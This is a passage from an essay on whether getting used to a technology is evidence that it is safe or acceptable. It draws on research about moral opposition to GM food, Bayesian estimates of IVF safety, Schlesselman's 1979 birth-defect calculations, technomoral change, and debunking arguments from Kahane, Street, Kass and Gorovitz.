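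A pilot study of 355 people also tested persuasion. Some participants rated ten arguments for GM food, including that it could prevent blindness among the world's poor, before answering the absolutism questions. The rest answered those questions first. Absolutists made up 29% of those who had seen the arguments and 35% of those who had not. That difference could easily be chance, but the study was too small to show that arguments don't work. If the two groups were about equal in size, the arguments could have lowered the share of absolutists by as much as 16 points.

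Edward Royzman and his colleagues replied that the supposed absolutists had not meant the answer they ticked. Someone who is sure that GM food is dangerous may find it hard to answer a question that assumes the risks are minor. *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food “Morally Absolutist”?* reports five studies in which most apparent absolutists misunderstood the key question, could not validly answer it, or both. When the researchers clarified the question and screened out people who could not validly answer it, absolutism fell to nearly zero. They also helped opponents imagine a world in which GM food was safe and useful, and most said they would welcome it there. People who can't suppose GM food to be safe may include its most committed opponents, so the screening may have removed them. The imagined world is better evidence, because most people changed their verdicts when the imagined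 facts changed.

A German survey of 636 people, reported in *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism* (Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof, 2023), gives the reply some independent support. In the survey, 76% were at least moderately opposed to genetically engineering food plants. Opponents agreed on average with 2.3 of three absolutist statements. Supporters agreed on average with 1.4 of three mirror-image statements, one of which was that the technology should be allowed however great the risks and however small the benefits. Hardly anyone can believe that literally, so some supporters were presumably just expressing approval of the technology. Some opponents may likewise have been expressing general disapproval when they agreed with the absolutist statements.

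But among opponents, those who were more strongly opposed did agree with more of the statements. The strongest opponents agreed with 2.7 on average and the moderate ones with 2.0, while strong supporters agreed with no more statements than moderate supporters did.

Scott and Rozin have since conceded that many people may not take the absolutist statements literally. They think such people may mean that they give consequences little weight, which would still be "something like a moral force". In *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025) report that 93% of opponents in France, 87% in Germany and 81% in the United States said they did not care about consequences. These opponents were also less willing than others to eat the food and more willing to campaign against it. But the data are older than the article, since the slides for a 2019 talk, *In Europe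 and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, contain almost the same percentages. The slides also show the original wording of the question, so the new article does not resolve Royzman's complaint about it.

The slides also report that 31% of absolutists changed their minds after a moral counterargument, compared with 15% after one about safety. They don't give sample sizes, so the figures may be unreliable. If they are accurate, some absolutists were open to reasons after all, especially when those reasons addressed their actual objection.

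Asking people to explain their opposition may better show how many object to the process itself. In *Is gene editing an acceptable alternative to castration in pigs?*, participants considered editing pigs' genes to prevent boar taint, an unpleasant flavour in pork from uncastrated males. An objection to any kind of genetic modification, usually a moral one, accounted for 38% of the opposition. This is well below 71%, though the two studies asked about different things.

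### Disgust or suspicion?

Scott and colleagues also asked participants to imagine people eating GM tomatoes, apples, tuna and milk. On a scale from 1 to 9, absolutists' disgust averaged 5.5, other opponents' 4.4 and supporters' 2.6. Disgust, but not anger, distinguished absolutists from other opponents. When the same participants considered fishing that kills dolphins, anger rather than disgust distinguished absolutists from other opponents.

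Gray and Schein (2016) calculated in *No Absolutism Here*, a commentary on this survey, that perceived harm accounted for 30 times more of the variation in absolutists' moral judgments than disgust did. Scott and her co-authors rejected the figure. But in their own analysis of who wanted legal restrictions, perceived risk had a stronger influence than disgust, with standardized coefficients of 0.55 and 0.12. They suspect that disgust also has an indirect effect, by making people think GM food is risky. Including that effect raised their estimate for disgust to 0.34.

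People may also say "disgusting" when they mean something other than disgust. Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath?*, asked 130 students how they reacted to seven unpleasant events, such as stepping in dog mess. Students who found these more "disgusting" were more opposed to GM food, but those who reported more nausea, gagging and loss of appetite, which the researchers regard as the core of disgust, were not. Feeling "creeped out" also predicted opposition, and the researchers interpret this feeling as fear of an uncertain threat.

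Inbar and Scott (2018) replied in *People respond to GM food with disgust more than fear*. They asked 1,559 Americans, Germans and French people to choose the face closest to their own reaction to someone eating GM food. For a modified apple, 23% chose a disgusted face and 19% a frightened one, so most chose neither. For modified salmon, the figures were 31% and 20%, and nearly half chose neither. Cusimano, Royzman and colleagues (2018) answered in *Measurement is the core disgust problem* that people react mainly with worry and suspicion, which the faces did not include, and that true disgust is close to absent.

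It matters whether opposition comes from worry or disgust, because a good safety record could relieve worry about an unknown danger, whereas disgust might fade only with contact, if at all. The evidence seems to favour worry, since perceived risk predicts opposition much better than disgust does. But researchers have mostly measured worry and disgust at the same time, so they can't say which came first.

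### Labels, pictures and explanations

Cultivated meat, which producers grow from animal cells instead of slaughtering an animal, meets a similar reaction. Studies by Michael Siegrist and others have found that people who see such food technologies as unnatural feel more disgust and are less willing to eat the products. In 2020 Siegrist and Christina Hartmann recommended saying less about the technology behind these foods and more about their resemblance to natural ones.

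Pictures can also make people think about how a food was made. Researchers showed 100 people a photograph of a ripe red apple, which scored 5.2 out of 7 for how positive it made them feel. The same apple with a syringe of green liquid stuck in it scored 3.3. No actual food had changed, though the syringe might suggest poison as easily as genetic modification.

Other researchers' advice is nearly the opposite of Siegrist and Hartmann's. Hingston and Noseworthy (2018), in *Overcoming Consumer Resistance to Genetically Modified Foods*, argue that moral opposition makes people discount the benefits of GM food. Related experiments found that this opposition weakened when the product was openly presented as man-made and people understood why it was made. Fast Casual's *Transparency* (2025) similarly describes a food industry study in which people became more willing to buy gene-edited pork, eggs,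 tomatoes and bananas after learning how and why producers use gene editing, a newer way of altering DNA. The industry has an interest in that finding, and the study measured willingness to buy, not moral acceptance.

Explaining how a product is made could raise sales, and so could keeping the process out of sight. An explanation gives people something to judge. Keeping the process out of sight may prevent an irrational reaction, or it may stop people from considering something they care about.

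### Why has opinion not settled?

American opposition to GM food has barely changed. Asked the same question, 64% of respondents were opposed in 2013 and 65% were opposed in the American sample that Inbar and colleagues presented in 2019. In 2018, IFT's *Research Confronts Consumer Attitudes Toward Genetically Engineered Foods* described consumers as still largely sceptical after more than 20 years of growth in the technology.

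The European evidence is harder to interpret because the surveys measured different things. Jauernig and colleagues cite a European Commission survey published in 2013 in which 61% felt uneasy about GM food, and another from 2019 in which 27% named it as a main concern. They describe this as a significant drop, but a person can feel uneasy about GM food and still worry more about other things.

Opposition to GM food is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that people accept whatever they are used to, because most Americans have had little conscious contact with GM food. According to an estimate in The New Atlantis' *European and American Views on Genetically Modified Foods*, 70% to 80% of the food Americans eat contains some GM ingredients, mainly from maize and soybeans, while very few GM fruits or vegetables are on sale. Someone who has eaten modified soy for twenty years without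 knowing it has had no chance to get used to the idea. People have, however, repeatedly heard the argument about GM food, including the nickname "Frankenfood". In a 2016 survey, more than a third of American adults thought GM food was worse for health than other food, as did half of those who had heard a lot about it.

Public opinion on GM food also fits poorly with the idea that evidence drives acceptance. Major scientific bodies have concluded that GM food is no riskier than conventional food. In a 2015 survey, 88% of the members of an American scientific association thought it was safe to eat, but only 37% of the public agreed. In 2013, 54% of Americans said they knew very little or nothing about biotechnology, so the evidence may never have reached most people. Or they may have heard it and not believed the source.

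Trust probably matters, mainly by affecting how dangerous people think the food is. A 2013 meta-analysis linked opposition to low trust in institutions. Scott and colleagues found in their survey that trust no longer predicted support for restrictions once they controlled for perceived risk and disgust. In *The Nature of Natural*, Scott suggests that people also use naturalness as a sign that they can trust a product, and rely on it more when they lack other signs, such as a familiar brand.

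GM food and IVF plausibly differ in personal benefit. IVF gives a couple a child, while a soybean that survives weedkiller mainly helps the farmer. Perceived benefits did not predict support for restrictions in the survey either, but this was a weak test because few GM products have offered shoppers a benefit they would notice. Visibility and trust explain the stalemate at least as well as benefit does, and all three explain it better than the number of years GM food has been on the market.

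A change in EU law may soon allow a better test. The EU has long regulated plants more by how breeders produced them than by what the plants are like. According to Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026), the European Parliament adopted rules on 17 June 2026 that exempt some gene-edited plants from the GM regime, depending on the number and type of changes to their DNA. If these plants reach the shops and people know it, pollsters can compare opinion before and after.

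### Can "unnatural" be a reason?

Critics think that calling a technology unnatural gives no good reason to object to it. *Dimensions of Naturalness* (Siipi, 2008) shows that "natural" has many meanings, which makes it easy to slide from one to another. Someone can show that a tomato is unnatural in the sense that humans altered it, and then treat it as unnatural in the sense that it is bad for us. Comstock, in *Ethics and Genetically Modified Foods*, finds no justification for objecting to genetic modification in itself, though he grants some merit to worries about its effects. Scott and Rozin add that natural things are not especially safe. By weight, 99.99% of the pesticides people eat are ones that plants make themselves, and they cause cancer about as often as commercial pesticides do. The herbal stimulant ephedra was linked to dozens of deaths before the United States banned it in 2003.

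However, it is not irrational to care about how a thing was made or obtained. A stolen painting looks the same as one the owner bought, and a steak from a tortured cow may taste the same as any other. Paul VI's distinction between the rhythm method and contraception was also about the means, since couples using either one wanted to avoid a pregnancy. So the people who rated Rozin's tomato paste lower were not necessarily confused.

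But theft wrongs the owner and torture wrongs the cow, so a defender of naturalness has to say what is wrong with inserting a gene. Scott and colleagues suggest two answers. People on the left may feel that nature belongs to the moral community and that we should not harm it, while people on the right may regard it as God's creation, which scientists should not redesign. Both are reasons, even if many people reject the premises. A third answer, that unnatural things are more likely to have hidden dangers, is a claim about consequences, so evidence can refute it.

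Whichever answer people give, they should apply it consistently. Plant breeders have long created new varieties by causing random mutations, and regulators have traditionally counted the results as conventional crops. *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops* notes that France has begun treating some herbicide-tolerant varieties made this way as it treats genetically engineered plants. Someone who objects to tampering with genes should find France's approach reasonable. If they learn about the mutations and still object only to inserted genes, they need another reason to treat the two differently. Otherwise, they may just be used to one process and not the other.

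## When familiarity is evidence about consequences

Someone who accepts crops bred through random mutation because the crops are familiar may have better grounds than they realize. People have eaten such crops for decades, and if the crops were poisonous, somebody would probably have noticed. Getting used to a technology doesn't in itself provide new information, but years of living with it usually do, because harm that could have appeared has not. A person who relaxes for that reason has learned something even without reading any studies, though how much depends on how likely they were to hear of any harm.

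### Experiments in living

The philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that the worth of different modes of life should be "proved practically", when anyone thinks fit to try them (quoted in Lee, 2003, *Experiments in Living*). He limited this freedom to conduct that does not injure others. IVF does not fit neatly within that limit, because the parents choose the experiment and the child bears much of the risk.

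Anderson (1991), in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, took Mill's life as the model of an experiment in living. Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, explains her reading. Mill's father brought him up on the principles of Jeremy Bentham, who thought that pleasure was the only good and that pleasures differed only in quantity. At twenty Mill fell into a depression, and Bentham's theory gave him no way to understand or escape it. Anderson counts this as evidence against the theory. In her view, a conception of the good passes the test if the person living by it finds it compelling and can use it to explain and resolve such a crisis.

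If Anderson is right, experience can test values as well as predictions about health. But Mill was only one pupil, and his misery may have come from his father's relentless teaching rather than from the theory.

Schliesser contrasts this personal test with the philosopher Ryan Muldoon's collective version, in which groups keep trying new ways of living together. Muldoon adds that these experiments can show why some existing arrangements work so well.

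Edmund Burke had given that last point more weight in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). He argued that an institution that has served people tolerably well for ages probably contains more experience than any single critic, so reformers should be very cautious about abolishing it. On this view, a new technology starts at a disadvantage that shrinks the longer it stays in use.

A practice's survival is good evidence about its consequences only if a harmful practice would probably have died out. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for centuries. Binding crippled the girls, but a family that gave it up alone risked leaving its daughter unmarried, so the practice lasted.

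### What a healthy birth proves

We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much an observation should change someone's confidence. We multiply the odds of one hypothesis against another by how many times as probable the observation is under the first as under the second.

Suppose that 20% of IVF babies have a serious abnormality on one hypothesis and 3% on the other, and that someone in 1978 thinks the two equally likely. A healthy baby has a probability of 0.97 if the lower rate is correct and 0.80 if the higher one is. Each healthy birth therefore multiplies the odds in favour of safety by 0.97/0.80, or about 1.21. After *n* healthy births in a row:

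odds in favour of safety = (0.97 ÷ 0.80)^*n*

One healthy birth raises confidence in safety only from 50% to about 55%. Ten raise it to about 87%, and twenty to about 98%. An abnormal birth counts for much more, because it multiplies the odds of safety by 0.03/0.20, or 0.15, which cancels about ten healthy births.

A few births can therefore rule out a disaster, but they reveal little about smaller dangers:

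| Abnormality rate if IVF is dangerous | Confidence in the 3% rate after 1 healthy birth | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 55% | 87% | 98% |
| 7% | 51% | 60% | 70% |
| 4% | 50% | 53% | 55% |

Public opinion formed much faster than this. When Gallup found 60% in favour of IVF in August 1978, the evidence of safety was one baby less than two weeks old. Even the 55% is too high, because doctors recognize only a little over a third of malformations at birth. One healthy-looking newborn should therefore raise confidence to only about 51%. Most people in favour were presumably relying on something else, such as sympathy for infertile couples.

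### How many births it would take

In 1979, James Schlesselman calculated for the Ethics Advisory Board how many IVF births researchers would need to study to detect an increase in birth defects. In a large American study of pregnancy, about 8.5% of births involved a major malformation detectable by the end of the first year. If IVF raised that rate to 13%, a study of 100 IVF births would have only a 32% chance of detecting the increase, while a study of about 500 would have a 90% chance. For a condition that rose from 3% to 7%, a 90% chance would require 191 births. Chromosome abnormalities affect only about 0.6% of live births, so researchers would need 2,000 births or more to detect even a doubling.

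He also insisted on comparing women who have IVF with similar mothers, because any differences in age or medical history could make IVF look harmful when it isn't, or hide a real harm. Even the normal rate of malformations was uncertain. The twelve institutions in the American study followed the same protocol, but the share of babies with only major malformations ranged from 4.0% to 9.3%.

Schlesselman concluded that IVF could cause many chromosome abnormalities without much effect on the babies born. He estimated that 40% to 50% of embryos that implant in the womb naturally have a chromosome abnormality, and that over 99% of those abnormal embryos die before birth. If IVF doubled the abnormalities at implantation, from 400 to 800 in every 1,000, only two or three more babies in 1,000 would be born with one. The rest of the damage would appear as miscarriages, which anyone judging IVF by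 its babies would miss. He therefore recommended studying early miscarriages. He thought women would bear more of the burden than children, because they would have to repeat the surgery and hormone treatment.

The absence of reported harm also means little if nobody is looking for it. Robert Foote, an expert on animal reproduction, told the board that he knew of no reports of abnormalities in the thousands of calves born after embryo transfer, but he said the calves still needed systematic follow-up. Doctors also introduced IVF in people without a formal evaluation. According to the National Academies' *Progress in Research*, the lack of an Ethics Advisory Board after 1980 in effect stopped US federal funding for many kinds of research on reproduction. Americans were getting used to IVF while their government funded little of the basic science.

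### How the forecast fared

Experience has refuted the frightening hypothesis that IVF would often produce children with serious abnormalities. RSC Bay Area, a Californian fertility clinic, cites an estimate that 5 million IVF children had been born by 2012, the vast majority of them very healthy. Parents and doctors would have noticed if one in five had a serious abnormality.

Experience has not shown that IVF is harmless, because no one could notice a small increase in birth defects by knowing a few IVF families. The clinic, which sells the treatment and so has no reason to exaggerate, puts the increase at about 1 percent. If that means one percentage point on top of Schlesselman's 8.5%, detecting it reliably would take about 8,000 births by his formula. If it means 1.01 times the normal rate, it would take over a million.

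In a study of single births summarized by the Guttmacher Institute, babies conceived through IVF were 4.4 times as likely as others to weigh less than 1,500 grams. The ratio fell to 1.5 after the researchers allowed for the mother's age, previous births and infertility, so differences between the mothers explained much of the apparent risk, but not all of it.

The clinic considers twins and larger multiple births the biggest risk of IVF, and doctors cause these by transferring more than one embryo. Schlesselman had taken his list of possible dangers from the biologist John Biggers, who was concerned with damage to chromosomes and genes, abnormal sperm, and harmful chemicals or physical conditions. The list did not include the number of embryos transferred. Long experience can reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for, and doctors could reduce this one fairly easily by transferring fewer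 embryos.

### What good results leave out

No one can answer an objection about embryos with health data. The theologian Paul Ramsey pointed out that anyone who believes an individual human life begins at conception must consider IVF immoral from the start, because the doctor has to be willing to discard embryos.

Facts about natural pregnancy might weaken that argument. By the estimates Schlesselman used, only 31 of every 84 naturally fertilized eggs become babies. Another theologian, George Lobo, argued that an early embryo is not yet human in the morally important sense, because so many are lost early and because an embryo may still split into twins. Critics can reply that infants once died in great numbers too, and this never made it permissible to kill one. The dispute is about what an embryo is, and getting used to IVF doesn't help settle it.

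Experience is also a poor guide to harms that come late or fall on everyone at once. Danaher and Sætra suggest that technology may tend to reduce the immediate drawbacks of a choice while increasing later or unnoticed ones. Drivers saw the benefits of the car straight away, but its effects on air quality and the climate took much longer to become clear. No driver could have detected climate change from their own journeys, so the satisfaction of millions of drivers was not evidence that the car was safe.

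The people who describe their experience may not be typical, either. Robert Owen ran the Scottish mill village of New Lanark in the early nineteenth century and presented it as an experiment that proved his principles of education and management. Schliesser notes that Owen did not share his data and that he profited immensely from the village. A couple who had a baby through IVF will probably talk about the treatment more than a couple who gave up after three failed attempts, and the grown children who speak up for IVF all owe their existence to it.

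Finally, satisfied people may have unconsciously adjusted their wishes to what is available to them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster called such preferences adaptive and illustrated them with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. This is a problem for Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* that a reasonably sensible person's own way of life is best because it is their own. If people can adapt to almost anything, their contentment is weak evidence that a way of life is good.

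Elster suggested a way to distinguish adaptation from learning. Someone who moves to a city and comes to prefer it may have learned what cities offer or may merely have adapted. If they return to the country and soon prefer that again, they had probably only adapted, because people don't usually unlearn things when their circumstances change. The end of Stockholm's congestion charge trial in July 2006 created a rough, unplanned version of this test. In September, about seven weeks after driving into the centre became free again, a majority still voted for the charge. That is a short time, but the result looks more like learning than adaptation.

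Adaptation can also explain why people first reject a technology. Before 1978, some couples with no hope of a child must have persuaded themselves that it was wiser to accept childlessness, and they may have disapproved of IVF partly because it unsettled them. So we should not assume that people judged the technology more independently before they became familiar with it.

### When a technology changes the standard

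The calculation about healthy births works because people before and after IVF agree that a serious abnormality is bad. But some technologies change what people count as good or bad. Swierstra argues in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change* (2013) that new technologies can destabilize the norms and values people need in order to discuss whether those technologies are desirable. He adds in *Identifying the normative challenges posed by technology's 'soft' impacts* (2015) that this is largely why some of technology's effects are morally ambiguous.

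Danaher and Sætra give the example of washing machines, which some scholars argue did not save women much work because people began to expect cleaner clothes. A family that can't imagine living without its washing machine is judging it by a standard of cleanliness that the machine helped to create.

The contraceptive pill is a harder case. Many people in 1960 would have counted more sex outside marriage as one of its harms, while many in 1975 counted it as a benefit. The two groups could have agreed on all the pill's effects and still disagreed about whether it had turned out well.

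Part of this change makes sense even by the old standard. According to figures Danaher and Sætra cite, effective contraception cut the risk of pregnancy from over 85% a year to under 5%. If people had condemned sex outside marriage mainly because it produced children nobody had planned to raise, they had less reason to condemn it once effective contraception was available. But *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* (Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel, 2022) describes a deeper change, in which privacy and reproductive autonomy replaced chastity and fidelity in public discussion of sexual morality. Someone who values chastity for its own sake would call that a loss, and evidence about the pill's effects could not prove them wrong.

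Nickel and colleagues imagine a world in which people urge chastity one year and celebrate reproductive autonomy the next, after the pill arrives. They simply adjust, as they might to a new country. Nickel and colleagues use this example against Swierstra's view that technology causes moral controversy by upsetting routines, since here the routine changes without controversy. They think controversy comes from moral uncertainty, when people don't know which values apply or how to apply them, and from the shared inquiry that follows.

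The acceptance of brain death involved a great deal of both reasoning and familiarity. In 1955 the neurologist C. Miller Fisher found that doctors had no language for describing comatose patients. Two years later anaesthetists sought guidance from Pope Pius XII, who left it to doctors to define death. A symposium in 1966 reached no agreement, and a Harvard committee proposed criteria in 1968. People argued for over a decade before the standard changed, so they were not just getting used to the idea. But people can also reason badly or toward a result they want, and critics have accused the committee of being too concerned with obtaining organs.

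Some disputes mix a question that experience can answer with one it can't. When home pregnancy tests appeared in the 1970s, many doctors feared that women would misread them, and in 1976 one wrote to a medical journal asking for laws to restrict such "potentially dangerous kits". Years of use could show how often women got the result wrong. But doctors and women were also arguing about who had the authority to say that a woman was pregnant, and evidence that the tests were reliable could not settle that by itself.

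Anderson's reading of Mill suggests that people who have lived under both an old moral standard and a new one can judge between them better than people who have known only one. Mill had lived by Bentham's principles and could say what they left out. Owen taught the children of New Lanark his principles from a very early age, so they had little to compare them with. By that measure, Catholic wives who tried the rhythm method before turning to the pill know more about the choice than their granddaughters.

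### When familiarity counts

Familiarity with a technology is evidence against a feared harm only if that harm, if real, would have appeared by now. IVF has been in use long enough for us to know whether the babies are healthy, but not how people conceived through it fare in old age, since the oldest of them, Louise Brown, turned 48 in 2026.

Somebody must also be able to connect the harm with the technology. Parents know their child was conceived through IVF, so they can report a problem and doctors can look for a pattern. Shoppers who don't know they are eating modified soy can't make that connection, so they have to rely on researchers who monitor the food supply. Everyone depends on researchers to detect small risks, because personal experience is never extensive enough.

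Familiarity is evidence about a technology's consequences only if people who were harmed by it or gave it up can say so, and others are free to abandon it if it goes badly. Otherwise it may last because people are stuck with it. Approval should also come after the experience that is supposed to justify it, so approval that appears within days of a new rule taking effect doesn't count. If people's standards have changed, the new verdict needs a defence that someone with the old standards could at least recognize as a reason.

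These conditions determine how much confidence people are entitled to, not why they feel confident. They hold fairly well for the fear that IVF would produce sick children, so someone who approves of IVF today has far better evidence than someone who approved in August 1978. But both may approve for the same reason, without ever having considered the evidence.

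## Whether a verdict is discredited by having come from habituation

Suppose a woman approves of IVF only because she got used to it, and has never looked at the evidence about the children's health. A critic might tell her that her approval counts for nothing. This would be a debunking argument, and it has three steps:

1. She judges IVF permissible because she got used to it.
2. People get used to things whether or not those things are permissible.
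3. So her judgment gives no support to the claim that IVF is permissible.

### The general form of the argument

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, compares beliefs of this kind to a belief formed by flipping a coin. The coin may land on the right answer, but a person who learns that their belief came from a coin flip can't reasonably keep holding it on that basis.

Most philosophers who use such arguments focus on evolution rather than habit. In *Ethics and Intuitions*, Peter Singer (2005) asked why our moral intuitions should have any authority if they are left over from our evolutionary history. In the best-known example, described by Kahane, many people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push someone in front of it to save five. The psychologist Joshua Greene suggests that we recoil from pushing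 because our ancestors lived with hand-to-hand violence for so long that they evolved a strong reaction to it, while indirect ways of killing are too recent to have produced one. Singer sees no moral significance in whether a way of killing was available a million years ago.

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, compares evolution's influence on our values to wind and tides pushing a boat bound for Bermuda. The boat might get there, but only by luck. Careful reasoning would not correct the course, in her view, because we can test moral judgments only against other moral judgments, which evolution has also influenced. She thinks the same problem arises for any cause that has affected enough of our moral judgments, if the best scientific explanation of its effect does not mention moral truth.

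Habituation to a technology affects a much narrower range of moral judgments than evolution, the influence Street discusses. Getting used to IVF may have changed what people think of IVF and similar treatments, but it has hardly changed what they think of cruelty, dishonesty or consent. They can therefore use those judgments to check their view of IVF.

### Unsupported does not mean false

A debunking argument can show that someone has no good grounds for a belief, but not that the belief is false. Kahane gives the example of Karl Marx, who some people think wrote about alienation because he had an agonizing skin disease. Even if they are right, anyone who wants to refute Marx has to find fault with his reasons. Similarly, the woman's approval of IVF might be worthless as evidence, and IVF could still be permissible.

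The argument is stronger against appeals to popular opinion. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Kahane quotes, considered attitudes that nearly everyone has because of evolution, such as minding future pain more than past pain. He thought that such an attitude might or might not be justified, but that nobody could defend it by pointing out that everyone shares it. If the large majority of Americans who accept IVF would have come to accept it by habit even if it were wrong, the size of that majority is not evidence that IVF is acceptable.

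However, it is hard to show that habit alone produced a verdict. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe in relativity, but that is no reason to doubt relativity. Kahane concludes that an irrelevant cause discredits a belief only if it excludes causes that do respond to the truth. Familiarity may have made some people calm enough to listen to the case for IVF, and it would then have helped cause their approval without discrediting it. Where habit and evidence both contributed, people should become less confident in proportion to habit's share. That share seems small if repetition softens judgments in ordinary life only as much as it does in experiments.

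### Early revulsion is open to the same charge

Someone in 1970 may have recoiled from IVF because it was strange, and things can seem strange whether or not they are wrong. So a critic who dismisses today's approval as habit needs further argument to show that the earlier revulsion was sounder. Kahane warns that debunking arguments often discredit more than their users intend. Singer has suggested that people may hold their views on abortion and euthanasia because Christianity dominated their society for two thousand years. Kahane points out that Nietzsche would have explained Singer's own utilitarianism in the same way.

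Learning that we draw a distinction for a poor reason also doesn't tell us which of the two judgments to give up. Greene argues that we neglect distant children in need only because our ancestors never met anyone far away, and he finds the neglect hard to defend once we know this. Kahane replies that evolution also explains why we care about people nearby, so we could equally conclude that we need not help anyone. If people accept IVF and reject cloning only because they are used to IVF and not to cloning, then to be consistent they must treat the two alike, but they could do so by rejecting both.

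Leon Kass argued in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* that in crucial cases revulsion expresses a wisdom that people can't fully put into words. Hardly anyone could give an argument against incest or cannibalism as strong as the horror they feel, but few would conclude that the horror is misplaced.

Kass had already reasoned this way about IVF in a 1979 paper for the Ethics Advisory Board. He asked readers to imagine that human embryos were a delicacy, like caviar. We would recoil from eating them, which suggests that we do not regard an embryo as mere meat. But he observed that when a woman miscarries, people do not mourn the fetus or hold a funeral for it. He concluded that an embryo deserves respect, though probably less than a fully developed human being. He therefore did not object to implanting embryos to give a married couple their own child, but he opposed creating embryos for experiments.

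Kass interpreted the common objection to paid surrogacy similarly. If there were nothing wrong with carrying another couple's child, he asked, why would it be wrong to earn a living by it? He thought people who objected to the payment had tacitly recognized that surrogacy itself degrades the woman. But people can admire a woman who gives her sister a kidney and still oppose a market in kidneys. Kass may be right that unease often has a reason behind it, but it can be hard to tell what the reason is.

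A more serious problem is revulsion's poor record. Bryan Caplan listed revulsion at interracial marriage among the repugnances that people did well to lose, and many who felt it would have called it wisdom too. If people can feel the same horror at incest and at interracial marriage, we can't tell from the horror alone which of them is wrong. Kass claims only that revulsion is wise in some cases, but we would need other grounds to identify those cases, and those grounds would then provide most of the justification. Revulsion can still be useful as a warning to look for a reason.

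### Gorovitz's reply

The philosopher Samuel Gorovitz also wrote for the Ethics Advisory Board, criticizing earlier articles by Kass and by the theologian Paul Ramsey. He dismissed the charge that IVF was unnatural. If "natural" means obeying the laws of nature, everything that happens is natural. If it means free of human interference, no medical treatment is natural. And if it means morally proper, calling IVF unnatural only restates the conclusion that it is wrong. Kass admitted in 1979 that his own writing about nature had been sloppy, but thought it might be just as mistaken to say that nature has no moral force.

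In 1971 Kass wanted research on IVF to stop until its safety was assured. Gorovitz replied that this standard would end medical research in general, because researchers study what they don't yet know, and that ignorance brings risk.

They also disagreed about where IVF would lead. Gorovitz pointed out that people can start down a slippery slope and stop. A man walking east from Omaha will drown in the Atlantic if he never stops, but this is no reason for him to stay at home. Kass replied to such critics that he was mainly asking what the justification for the first step already allowed, not predicting what would happen. If doctors may use IVF because infertility deserves treatment by any available means, the same principle would allow surrogacy and even artificial wombs. Gorovitz accepted that how people justify the first step matters a great deal.

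Habituation is a problem for Gorovitz's answer because he relied on people's judgment to stop them in time. A skier can stop partly because sliding downhill does not make the rocks at the bottom seem safer. But if each new reproductive technology makes the next one seem more ordinary, people may reach a point they would once have refused to approach and see no reason to stop. Gorovitz could reply that they might be right by then, but he would need a reason to think so other than that they no longer object.

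If neither revulsion nor calm counts for much, it matters who has to produce an argument. Gorovitz thought that those who wanted to prohibit research on embryos had to show why. Kass thought the burden lay with the researchers, who would have to find a clear natural boundary between early and late embryos before treating the early ones with less respect. On the question of moral acceptance, Gorovitz's view seems more plausible, since something is permissible if there is no sufficient objection to it. But people may know of no objection to a very new technology only because nobody has had time to discover one.

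### Kass on his own change of mind

In 1979 Kass still opposed IVF research on balance, but less strongly than before, and he could not decide whether this was a good thing. He wrote that the change might have come from greater understanding or from "greater callousness". A colleague told him that his milder tone ironically demonstrated how people get used to their technological nightmares.

On risk, though, Kass could explain why he had changed his mind. He now thought IVF need only be no more dangerous to the child than ordinary conception, since society lets known carriers of genetic diseases have children and a stricter standard for infertile couples would be unfair. He also thought that critics, presumably including himself, had paid too much attention to bodily harm and too little to what was distinctive about IVF, such as its effect on family ties. Whether or not these reasons are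 good, we can examine them without knowing anything about Kass's feelings.

He said less about why his general unease had faded. He mentioned that abortion rulings and changing sexual customs had since challenged the same values more seriously than IVF did. That might be a reason to worry less about IVF in particular, or it might be resignation. Even a thoughtful critic examining his own mind could not tell how much of his change of view came from habit, so we should not expect poll respondents to do much better.

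### When habituation removes a distortion

A process that does not respond to the truth, such as habituation, can still make someone's judgments more reliable if it removes something that was interfering with them. A surgeon who no longer flinches at incisions has not learned that surgery is permissible, but her judgment may well have improved because the flinch was a distraction. Similarly, alcohol wears off whatever the truth may be, yet people judge better sober. The debunking argument's inference from a verdict's cause to its worthlessness does not account for this kind of improvement.

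Habituation can also remove a reaction that people need. A surgeon who no longer minds blood but still stops when a patient withdraws consent has probably lost only a distraction, but if she no longer notices that her patients are in pain, she has become callous. One way to tell the difference is to see whether people who have got used to a practice still distinguish between better and worse cases of it. Australians did in 1993, when they were far more willing to approve of unpaid surrogacy than of commercial surrogacy. By contrast, people in experiments judged a company's misdeeds less harshly after reading about them repeatedly. The misdeeds were no less bad, so these people seem to have lost some of their sensitivity.

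This check does not settle every case, because people may disagree about what the original reaction was to. In the 1970s scientists complained that the phrase "test-tube baby" made people's flesh creep and was inaccurate, since the embryo spent only a few days in a flat dish. If people were reacting to the glassware, they lost nothing of value when the feeling faded. But Kass thought the phrase captured the important fact that human life now began in a laboratory, under a scientist's eye and control, instead of in the womb. If that matters morally, people who no longer feel uneasy have stopped noticing something real. Psychologists can't tell us whether it matters, because that is part of the moral question about IVF.

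### Reasons that come later

A belief with a poor origin can acquire good support. Kahane allows that even if Marx's illness had given him his ideas, he might later have looked for good reasons and kept the ideas because of them. A woman who got used to IVF in the 1980s and later read the medical studies could be in the same position.

Kahane distinguishes this from rationalization, in which the wish to keep a belief also determines which reasons a person finds convincing. The two can look the same to an observer, since the person can list her reasons in both cases. They differ in how she would respond if those reasons failed. If she would reconsider her verdict on IVF after learning that the studies were fraudulent, the verdict now rests on them, but if she would look for other studies until she found some that suited her, it probably still rests on habit.

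Her reasons might be good even if they are not what moves her. Kahane therefore distinguishes whether a belief is justified from whether it could be. He sees little point in looking for new support for a belief that rested only on a discredited intuition, because we normally look for support when we already have some reason to think the belief true. But that advice does not suit practices such as IVF, because couples, doctors and governments have to decide what to do about them. They need to know whether there is a good case for IVF, even if most of its supporters have never thought about one.

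### If there is no moral truth to track

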